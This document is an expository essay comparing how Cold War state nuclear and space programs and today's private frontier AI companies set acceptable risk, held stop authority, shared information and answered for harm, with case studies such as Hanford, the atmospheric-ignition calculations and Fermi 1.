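# Who controls safety decisions in state and private frontier technology programs

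## The programs compared and the four questions asked of them

During the Second World War and the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, nuclear reactors and spacecraft in programs that their governments owned or directed. Private companies lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each of these technologies can harm people who have no part in making it, so someone has to decide how much danger to accept. Who made that decision in the state programs, and who makes it in the AI companies, is relevant to two current proposals. Nationalization would give the state ownership or direct command of frontier AI development. Internationalization would place that development, or authority over it, in a body that several governments run.

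### The programs

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and a month later gave command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had worked on the Pentagon. By the end of the war, Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion on factories, towns and university research. In *The Manhattan Project*, an official Department of Energy history, Gosling (2010) calls speed and secrecy the "watchwords" of the effort. Groves took unproven methods of making bomb material from the laboratory to full-scale plants, skipping the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. In 1946 Congress moved the work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran weapons production from 1947 to 1975 and later took on the conflicting duties of promoting and regulating nuclear power.

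The US nuclear weapons complex is the network of laboratories, factories and test grounds that grew out of the Manhattan Project. Its facilities are usually contractor-operated, meaning that the government owns them and pays private firms to run them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2021), the wartime program also relied on hundreds of smaller, privately owned sites, and in the early 1950s the AEC concentrated much of their work in a few large plants of its own. These included Savannah River in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium, and Rocky Flats near Denver, which made the plutonium cores of warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study for Congress, listed fifteen principal sites with about 116,000 workers in total. The Department of Energy, which has owned the complex since 1977, now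 keeps nine sites for weapons work.

Congress created NASA, the civilian space agency, in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. President Kennedy later gave it the task of landing people on the Moon through the Apollo program. NASA contracted out most of the work. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the number of contractor employees on the program at 36,500 in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, and estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the agency's budget in that decade was spent on contracts.

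The US naval reactor program builds and maintains the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs jointly to the Navy and the Department of Energy, and a single director heads both parts for an eight-year term. According to the Department of Energy (2025), the law gives the program "total responsibility" for its reactors, from research and design through operation to disposal, including radiation safety, environmental safety and crew training. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed the program in 1991 after a House subcommittee chairman grew concerned about safety allegations and the program's limited outside oversight.

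In August 1945, Stalin's government set up a special committee under the security chief Lavrentiy Beria to direct work on a Soviet atomic bomb. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was chosen to hide its purpose, took over the work in 1953. It ran mines, reactors, weapons plants and closed cities. A separate Ministry of Energy and Electrification operated most civilian nuclear power stations, including Chernobyl.

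Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large models and sell access to them, much of it through the data centers of a few cloud providers. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine learning models that firms built in 2023 and two that governments built. Several of the companies write and publish a safety framework, which states which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that can improve itself.

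### Safety tradeoffs

A safety tradeoff is a decision to accept some risk of harm in return for speed, capability, money or military readiness. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago branch of the bomb research, made one in the autumn of 1942. He was short of time and using whatever space he could find, so he had Enrico Fermi's team build the first nuclear reactor in a racket court under the grandstand of a Chicago sports field. He didn't tell Groves or the scientific committee that oversaw the research. When they found out in November, Gosling writes, they pictured a chain reaction running wild in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists that included Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger, then let it go ahead. The reactor ran at half a watt on December 2 and harmed nobody. Fermi's calculations had indicated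 that an accident was unlikely, but Compton had still traded some safety for speed, and the people of Chicago bore whatever risk remained without knowing about it.

Anthropic faced the same kind of choice in 2026 over Mythos, a model that by the company's account outperforms humans on some tasks in cybersecurity and cyberattack. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In effect, it gave up wider sales to lower the risk of misuse. It still accepted some risk, because each partner with access was another place where the model could leak or be misused. In return, the partners could use the model to find weaknesses in software that many people depend on.

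### The four questions

"Control" covers several powers that different people can hold, so we use four narrower questions to distinguish them.

Who sets the acceptable risk? Sometimes a rule or a published standard sets it in advance. Often, as in Chicago, someone with a deadline sets it by deciding to proceed. An AI company sets a level of risk when it writes a safety framework, and its managers set one again each time they decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

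Who can stop the work? Stop authority is the recognized power to halt a test, a launch, a training run or a release on safety grounds. The power has to be recognized because almost anyone can object. The grounds matter because managers also halt work for other reasons. In December 1943 Groves shut down the first of the giant magnetic machines that separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted its coils. A manager who would do that may still not stop a working machine when the danger is uncertain and the schedule is tight.

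Neither power is much use to people who do not know what is happening, so it matters who can find out. US law treats information on nuclear weapons and materials as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. Even before that law, many Manhattan Project workers did not learn what they had been making until they heard radio reports of Hiroshima. AI companies keep commercial secrets instead. Outsiders get a partial view through pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before its developer releases it.

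Another question is which people or institutions answer for harm, whether by paying compensation, cleaning up, losing a contract or a job, or standing trial. The legal route depends on who owns the program. An injured person can sue a company in the ordinary way, but under sovereign immunity can sue a government only where it has consented.

The Chicago pile shows how much the answers can differ within one program. Compton decided how much risk to accept. Groves had the authority to stop the work, but he did not know about it until construction had begun. If the experiment had gone wrong, wartime secrecy would have made it very hard for residents to learn whom to blame.

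### State and private as ends of a range

The labels "state" for the Cold War programs and "private" for the AI companies describe ownership, but contractors did much of the work in the state programs. The 1946 law made the AEC the exclusive owner, with a few exceptions, of plants that produced bomb material, and private employees ran those plants. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves had recruited DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, General Electric, Westinghouse and dozens of other firms, partly by appealing to their executives' patriotism. DuPont resisted at first and warned him that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. The arrangement continued for decades after the war. In 1991, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, Westinghouse ran Hanford, Savannah River and the uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, while AT&T ran Sandia National Laboratory and the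 University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

The AI companies started at the private end of the range and have moved toward the middle. By mid-2026 the US government owned none of the leading developers, yet it had directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and an executive order had invited companies to give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. This is usually called soft nationalization, meaning growing state control over privately owned companies through contracts, export rules, reviews and security requirements. The Cairo Review argues that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership. That may be too simple, because the Review also reports that another private company, Amazon's cloud business, had warned officials about Fable 5. China is at a different point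 in the range. Its leading developers are mostly private or partly private firms, and Beijing steers them through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

| Program | Owner | Operator | Customer | Safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | US Army | Private firms and universities | US Army | None outside the project |
| US weapons complex, from 1947 | AEC, later Department of Energy | Private firms and universities | US armed forces | Mostly the owner; environmental agencies from the 1980s |
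| NASA in the Apollo years | US government | NASA, with private contractors | US government | NASA |
| US naval reactors | Navy and Department of Energy | Navy crews; contractors at laboratories | US Navy | The program itself |
| Soviet nuclear ministries | Soviet state | State enterprises and institutes | Soviet military and power grid | The ministries, with a separate state committee from 1983 |
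| US frontier AI companies | Private investors and shareholders | The companies, often on cloud providers' machines | Consumers, businesses and governments | No licensing body; company frameworks and voluntary federal review |

The two eras differ more in the customer column than in the owner column. Cold War programs worked mainly for the state that paid for them, while AI companies sell to almost everyone. The eras look alike in the regulator column, because in nearly every row the builder largely polices itself. After weapons production had halted, High Country News reported that the Department of Energy was the only federal agency exempt from the national workplace safety regulator, and the department and its contractors were supposed to enforce the standards on themselves.

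### Limits of the comparison

The evidence from the two eras is uneven. Groves commissioned a secret history of the Manhattan Project in late 1944. The declassified text began to appear online only in July 2013, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, and the department redacted part of it. The record on frontier AI covers only a few years and is also incomplete. The full details of the Fable 5 dispute "remain classified or disputed", according to The Cairo Review, and the Commerce Department took down a web page about its voluntary testing arrangements shortly after posting it. Historians have had decades to uncover the failures of the state programs, while comparable failures at AI companies may still be hidden from outsiders. A longer list of Cold War failures is therefore weak evidence that companies handle risk better.

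Bombs and reactors also differ from software that companies supply to more than a billion people. Klyman and Piliero see a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work but none in AI, where a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. The nuclear line is less firm than they suggest, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs, but the contrast is real. They are also right that very little can stop a model's spread once its developer releases it for anyone to download. However, they argue mainly against borrowing controls that keep a technology from passing between countries. The difference between uranium and software matters less for who makes the decisions inside the organization that builds the technology. It matters more when someone has to answer for harm, because a leaking waste tank is in a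 known place, while investigators may struggle to trace an injury to one model among many.

Six programs are also too few to isolate the effect of ownership. The state programs were driven by an arms race or a space race, and most worked in secret. No company has ever built an atomic bomb independently, so there is no private equivalent to compare. Pollution is one problem that could be wrongly attributed to ownership. The Office of Technology Assessment found widespread contamination at the government's weapons sites, but it also noted that many of the problems resembled those at private factories that had released toxic waste. Federal pollution rules had until then focused mainly on private industry, so state ownership may have let the dumping continue longer, but on this evidence it did not create the practice. Programs with the same owner allow a clearer comparison. The naval reactor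 program and the weapons plants both belonged, wholly or in part, to the Department of Energy. One director was responsible for every aspect of the naval reactors, while in 1991 the department relied on nine contractors to run the weapons sites.

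## How Cold War nuclear programs decided how much risk to accept

Arthur Compton accepted the risk of the Chicago reactor on his own authority. American scientists and officials used more elaborate methods to decide on larger nuclear risks. Physicists calculated whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, a chemical company negotiated with the Army over where to put reactors and how to build them, and a Pentagon official wrote numerical limits on the chance that a weapon would explode by accident.

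### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release far more energy. He asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

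Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and left to tell Compton, his superior. Bethe stayed, worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely." Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back.

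Compton was on vacation beside a lake in Michigan. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he and Oppenheimer concluded that they had to press ahead, because German scientists might be building a bomb too, and that the physicists should calculate the danger in the meantime. (Nautilus dates the visit to July 1943. Bethe's date of 1942 fits better with a discussion that began in Berkeley, before Los Alamos existed.)

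The physicists calculated whether fusion in hot air would produce energy faster than the air radiated it away, which a fire would need in order to spread. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei reacted as readily as theory allowed and that every reaction was of the most energetic kind. Even at about 35 billion degrees, more than a hundred times hotter than a fission bomb, the air would lose energy 60 times faster than it gained it. In the laboratory's technical history, written just after the war, the philosopher David Hawkins concluded that "science and common sense" ruled the danger out.

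The best-known version of the argument that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere is Los Alamos report LA-602, written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller in August 1946, after the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, but they did not publish it. In LA-602, they found it disquieting that the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose. A little above 100 billion degrees, the energy lost was only about 1.6 times the energy gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their reasons for not worrying. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic meters, and even then the light from the hot air would carry off extra energy as it collided with electrons. They still recommended more work because the argument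 was complicated and had little experimental support.

The idea of a numerical threshold comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton for The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the earth had been above roughly three in a million, and that the figure was slightly lower. Later writers disagree on the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

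Bethe rejected the whole account. When a radiation physicist repeated the figure in 1975, he replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Nautilus gives another reason to distrust the interview, which is that many of Compton's quotes in it match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. In that memoir, Compton described a stricter test than Buck did: nobody should build a bomb unless the physicists could firmly conclude that it would not explode the air or the sea.

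Bethe was right about the physics, but a numerical estimate of the risk could still make sense because any proof that something is impossible has some chance of containing a mistake. One scientist who worked on the estimates recalled, in an interview on Web of Stories, that postwar studies had improved on an "assurance of one in a million." In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then reasoning further beyond known facts. Los Alamos later made an error of this type. In 1954 its designers expected about six megatons from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test and got fifteen, because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Neither LA-602 nor the technical history estimates the chance of such an error in the calculations about igniting the atmosphere.

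The physicists who calculated the risk of a runaway reaction worked for the Manhattan Project, and the project's leaders decided to continue without consulting anyone outside it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the risk with civilian leaders. In Germany, the question did reach Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had not given him a clear answer about runaway reactions and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a "glowing star."

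Outsiders could take part only after the war. Bethe (1946) answered public worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* before the Navy's tests at Bikini. He argued that the air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, while carbon takes millions of years to burn even in the 20-million-degree center of a star. He also thought any improved bomb would need to be checked again before its test. The same month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist with no background in nuclear work, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a tiny risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bethe's colleagues forwarded the letter to Groves, but it isn't clear that anything changed. LA-602 stayed secret until 1973.

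### DuPont at Hanford

The physicists building the atomic bomb judged for themselves whether it could ignite the atmosphere. At Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, they had to work with a contractor that worried more about accidents than they did.

Compton began looking for a reactor site in the spring of 1942. According to the Department of Energy's *The Selection of Hanford, WA*, he first favored the Indiana dunes on Lake Michigan, which were close to his Chicago laboratory and to heavy industry. He then decided the dunes were too exposed and too small, and accepted Oak Ridge, Tennessee. That autumn Groves asked DuPont to build the plant. The company was deeply concerned about the hazards of making plutonium on a large scale. Groves also had doubts about Oak Ridge, because it was close to Knoxville and short of electric power.

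DuPont was slow to agree to take on the government's plutonium work. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reproduces an agreement in which the company and the government recorded how this happened. In August 1942 DuPont lent engineers to the Chicago laboratory without learning what the work was for. In November it sent staff to review the plutonium research for three days. They reported "obvious grave difficulties" but no fatal obstacle, and stressed that the company had no experience in the field. When the government asked DuPont to go ahead, the company suggested first comparing plutonium with the other routes to a bomb. A five-member committee, including three DuPont employees, made the comparison in six days. The government then asked again and insisted when DuPont was still reluctant. The company signed a preliminary contract on December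 21.

DuPont and the government knew that an accident could be severe. Water would cool each reactor, or "pile," and they wrote that if the flow stopped for even a few seconds, "disaster of catastrophic proportions may immediately result." In the case they described, the control rods also fail, and water near the center of the pile begins to boil within three seconds. Because water absorbs neutrons, its loss speeds up the reaction, which boils away more water. The uranium vaporizes, bursts the pile open and burns on contact with the air, and the radioactive smoke kills or injures people until the wind has diluted it. Both parties believed that rising temperature would slow the reaction before it went that far, but their experiments had not settled whether it would. Even if the reaction leveled off, the uranium could still catch fire once its aluminum jackets melted.

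The planned distances between reactors, and between the plant and nearby towns, grew between December 1942 and September 1943. Compton saw little need to separate the reactors as a precaution against accidents and suggested placing them one mile apart to make sabotage harder, but the 1943 plan placed them six to seven miles apart. His scientists had wanted the nearest town to be ten miles from the exclusion area, while the final specifications allowed no town of more than 1,000 people within twenty miles of the operating area. The government bought about 195 square miles for the plant and leased another 400 around it to keep people out.

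DuPont had help in securing these protections. Compton's laboratory drew up the first exclusion zones, including four miles around each chemical separation plant, and Groves took a close interest in radiation hazards. The Chicago scientists told Groves in early 1943 that a sudden release might be dangerous 40 miles away in some weather. Yet Pasco was 33 miles from the nearest reactor, Yakima was 36, and the village for the plant's own workers was 26. The planners accepted these distances because they needed a large river, hydroelectric power and a railroad. Residents of Pasco and Yakima could not object because the hazard was kept secret.

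DuPont's caution also affected the design of the reactors. The 1943 plan gave each one about 1,500 tubes for uranium and cooling water. The physicist John Wheeler, who worked with DuPont in Delaware, kept worrying that by-products of fission might absorb neutrons and "poison" the reaction. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, a Chicago physicist, credits Wheeler's worry for the company's conservative choice of size. According to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start-up*, a DuPont engineer named Worthington ordered one-third extra capacity, as was normal in chemical plants. Some physicists in Chicago thought the extra tubes were a waste of time. When the first reactor started in September 1944, it lost power within hours because one by-product, xenon-135, was absorbing neutrons. The operators loaded the spare tubes, and the reactor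 ran steadily with about 1,950 of its roughly 2,000 tubes in use.

The spare tubes protected production more than people, since a poisoned reactor simply stops. They still show that an engineering firm's habits could catch an error that many of the country's best physicists had missed. Physics Today suggests that without the tubes the United States would probably have had to invade Japan, but this is doubtful because the Hiroshima bomb used uranium from Oak Ridge.

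DuPont, a private firm, could insist on more land and more tubes in an Army project mainly because it could refuse the job. Few companies could design, build and run a plant of this size, and Gosling describes how Groves tried to draw DuPont in by asking for its appraisal of the project and giving it seats on the review committee. A refusal would have delayed the Army by months. DuPont had little to gain by accepting. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, so it took a fee of one dollar above its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, adds that it had to return any overhead allowances it did not spend. The government also agreed to indemnify the company. With no profit at stake, DuPont was freer to ask for the extra land and tubes.

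Once DuPont had signed, it controlled the engineering. It demanded full charge of the plutonium project, and Groves and Compton welcomed this because they trusted its organization. The Chicago physicists, Gosling writes, "chafed under DuPont domination." Compton saw no reason to keep a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after the main plant had moved to Washington State, and wanted to do the research in or near Chicago. DuPont got the pilot plant it wanted in Tennessee, although the University of Chicago had to run it.

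DuPont had less influence over the schedule. The government wanted the pilot plant and the full-scale plant built at the same time, though the pilot reactor's maximum output was only 0.4 percent of the output planned for each large reactor. By September 1943, scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and DuPont had committed to producing a pound a day. The company continued building even though it agreed with the government that "no precautions will guarantee safety."

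### The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion

Hanford's builders limited risk with distance and spare parts. After the war, the armed services had to decide what risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to accept, in an arsenal that grew to more than 31,000 weapons by 1967. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapons accidents, describes an early attempt. In 1955 an Army office looked up how often earthquakes, floods and tornadoes had struck the United States, and proposed allowing nuclear accidents to be as frequent as natural disasters of similar destructiveness. It therefore accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that a hydrogen bomb would explode in the country, and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. But unlike the frequency of earthquakes, the risk of a nuclear accident depended partly on the Army's own choices about how many bombs to keep and where to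 put them.

The standards that lasted came after two bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. In both, the conventional explosives inside hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who handled nuclear weapons matters with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the AEC numerical limits for new weapons. In normal storage and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation could not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life. In an accident such as a fire or a crash, it could not exceed one in a million. Both limits applied before anyone sent the signal that prepares the weapon for use.

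Walske's letter also set a criterion called one-point safety. A modern weapon fires its explosives at several points at once so that they squeeze the nuclear core evenly. A bullet or a fire is more likely to set them off at a single point. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. This criterion concerns the shape and materials of the explosive and core, while the other limits depend largely on the wiring, since a burned or crushed circuit may send current to the detonators.

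Because no laboratory could crash a million bombs to check these numbers, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, looked for designs that would fail safely for simple physical reasons. They isolated the detonation circuits behind "strong links," switches that close only when they receive a unique signal and that can survive a severe accident. They also added "weak links," parts that the weapon needs to detonate and that a fire would destroy before the strong links failed. Sandia developed this system in the early 1970s, and the first weapons to use it entered service in 1977.

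The military and the weapons laboratories split authority over the risk. The military specified what a weapon had to do and the conditions it would meet between the factory and the target. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear parts and Sandia designed the rest, for the AEC and later the Department of Energy. The armed services held the finished weapons and decided how to deploy them. A laboratory could therefore refuse to certify a new design but could not take an old bomb off an aircraft. This mattered because the 1968 limits covered new weapons, and thousands of older ones were still in service.

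In November 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler formally raised the problem in a letter to Major General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons work at the AEC. Fowler explained that designers had expected most bombs carried by aircraft to stay in storage bunkers, apart from short trips between them. The Air Force was instead keeping many of them on bombers ready for takeoff, close to fuel and engines. Sandia could no longer be confident that the older weapons were safe enough in an accident on one of these bombers. Fowler recommended that the government fit the older weapons with modern safety devices, restrict their use on alert aircraft or retire them.

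The government took more than fifteen years to fully address his warning. The AEC closed two months after the letter. Officials at its successor agencies studied the problem, but the Air Force preferred to spend its money on new weapons, which would have the safety devices anyway. Waiting another year seemed reasonable if replacements were coming, but they were often late. In September 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with nuclear weapons on board. It burned for about three hours while a strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. The B28 bomb, one of the types that worried Sandia most, stayed in the arsenal until about 1991.

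Pressure from outside the weapons program helped end the delay, as it had in the early 1960s when members of Congress pushed for locks on weapons in Europe. In the spring of 1990, newspapers reported the laboratories' concerns about several weapons. In June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered one of them, the short-range SRAM-A missile, removed from bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile.

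The Drell panel reported in December 1990 that only about half of US weapons had the modern electrical safety system and about a quarter had explosives that resist fire and impact. Twenty-two years after Walske's letter, most of the stockpile still needed changes to meet the modern criteria, unless the government retired it. New three-dimensional computer simulations had shown that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some weapons than designers had believed. The panel was also troubled by a recent design, the warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. The Navy had chosen a more sensitive explosive because the safer kind is heavier and would have reduced the missile's range or the number of warheads it carried. The split in authority allowed the Navy, as the customer, to trade some safety for performance.

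It is easy to take comfort from the fact that no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Defense Department has officially acknowledged 32 serious accidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Suppose that each of n accidents has the same independent probability p of causing a nuclear detonation. The chance that none does is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

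If each of the 32 accidents had a one in a million chance of causing a detonation, the 1968 limit, the chance of at least one detonation was about 1 in 31,000. If the chance per accident was one in a thousand, the total was about 3 percent. If it was one in a hundred, the total was about 28 percent, which leaves a 72 percent chance of no detonation in any of the 32 accidents. The clean record therefore doesn't show whether the weapons met the standard or missed it by a factor of ten thousand.

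These values of p are illustrative. The true probability of a nuclear detonation differed between accidents. It was zero in several early crashes because the crews had not put the nuclear core in the bomb, but in other accidents it may have been much higher. After a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps of its arming sequence. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The official list also leaves out lesser incidents. According to a Sandia study cited by Schlosser, at least 1,200 weapons were involved in significant incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968, though many of the incidents were minor.

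Under the limit for normal conditions, one in a billion per weapon, an arsenal of 31,000 weapons would have a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that at least one detonates during its life. That is nearly the same as the chance from 32 accidents at one in a million each. Whether it is low enough is a judgment about values as well as engineering. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) discusses the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and early risk analyst, that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. The paper argues that Americans largely set safety thresholds this way during the Cold War, and that AI companies have broken with the practice. Starr's proposals for civilian nuclear power support this argument better than the weapons program does. Walske kept the decision away from the engineers,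 but he gave it to the department that wanted the bombs, and the people living near the air bases had no part in it.

### Military urgency as a pressure on safety

Managers of the nuclear programs were under pressure to hurry even though they had no sales to lose. At Los Alamos, planners knew roughly when the factories would deliver enough material for a bomb, and from then on they counted every month of delay as a loss to the war. The person weighing the danger was therefore also responsible for the deadline. Managers at an AI company are in a similar position, because they write its risk thresholds and also depend on its releases. Delay costs the company sales and investment, and a rival may release first, so critics often blame commercial pressure for weak safety.

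Military urgency was harder to question than commercial urgency because it rested on secret estimates of an enemy. Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead in 1942 because they feared a German bomb, though Germany had mostly given up trying to build one that year, according to Inside Science. Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and fear of a surprise attack was one reason the US kept armed bombers on alert. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four. AI companies also guess at what their rivals are doing, but they can at least test a rival's product once it is on sale.

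The sense of urgency also continued after the emergencies that caused it had ended. Germany surrendered two months before the first atomic test, and the project did not slow down. Fowler wrote his letter in peacetime, during détente with the Soviet Union, and the weapons he worried about stayed in service because readiness and new designs came first in the budget. The Air Force could postpone the safety work year after year without having to argue that the old bombs were safe.

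At Hanford, the private company, DuPont, was more cautious than the state, so ownership does not determine which side will want to hurry. DuPont earned one dollar for the work and expected to leave the business, while the Army wanted plutonium as soon as possible. An AI company that earns money from each release has incentives closer to the Army's than to DuPont's. A government takeover meant to protect the public would remove the company's need for sales, but it might also bring a military customer with its own deadlines.

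## Who could stop the work in Cold War programs

At Hanford and on the bomber bases, the people who judged the danger were usually also responsible for output. The common remedy is to separate the two duties, so that whoever can stop the work loses nothing by stopping it. In the United States, the standard argument for separation is based on the history of the AEC. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to promote the new industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to make weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties were incompatible within one agency. Willard Libby, one of the five commissioners, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

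### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Liquid sodium, which reacts violently with water, would cool it. Two months earlier, a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted within about two seconds during a test. Under some conditions, the reaction in the Idaho breeder had sped up as it grew hotter, whereas the reaction in a safe reactor should slow down.

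The AEC took advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The panel wrote on June 6 that it had too little evidence that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard," and that it doubted the company could get enough evidence on its schedule (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). Some members wanted a prototype built at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the panel, was more optimistic about the known problems, but he warned that new technology always brings surprises, some from details that look trivial. He thought the panel should take the most cautious view and leave the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident to accept.

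The commissioners had reasons to hurry. Many Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors itself, and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss wanted to show that private industry would build them. In late June he told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1 on August 8, although his agency had not yet decided whether to permit it. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the panel's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The AEC then offered the full letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseer in Congress, and asked it to keep the letter confidential, but the committee sent it back. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Its officials argued that advisers would be less useful if their advice became public while a decision was pending.

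In early August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray opposed. The AEC's staff believed the company could solve the safety problems before the reactor ran. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but said waiting "might delay a very important program." Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but his colleagues declined.

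The AEC's advisory panel could only advise, but the AEC did not simply overrule it. The permit covered only construction, and the panel's chairman privately told his colleagues that the AEC had not gone against their advice, since it now planned to tie the project to more research. The AEC was also keeping risks from the state's governor, so the people around Detroit could not object to them.

Three labor unions with many members in the area objected, partly because organized labor favored publicly owned power. They won in a federal appeals court in 1960 and lost in the Supreme Court a year later. Writing for the majority, Justice Brennan held that the AEC could wait to make a definite safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The unions feared that by then the AEC would be unwilling to waste an enormous investment. Brennan answered that the law did not let the AEC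 consider the company's investment and that the company was building at its own risk. But the AEC had also staked its own reputation on the project, and no rule could keep that from influencing the commissioners. Justice William Douglas dissented, calling the AEC's approach "light-hearted."

The dispute changed the procedure. In 1957 Congress established the advisory panel in law, made its reports on license applications public and required a hearing on every reactor. Congressional staff also considered a separate safety agency but advised against it because there were too few qualified people to run it.

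Fermi 1 started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, some of its fuel melted because a loose zirconium plate, which the designers had added late as a safety measure, had blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core. Nobody was hurt and the containment building held. In 1956 the panel had worried mainly about a runaway reaction, but the actual cause was closer to the trivial surprise that Brooks had predicted. A prototype with the same plate might have revealed the problem. More than three years after the accident, the panel was still reviewing preparations to restart the reactor, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

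### Emergency core cooling

The AEC's next safety dispute concerned ordinary water-cooled reactors. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the largest in operation produced about 200. A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the molten core of a large reactor might break through its containment building. Public safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. No one had tested such a system in a working reactor.

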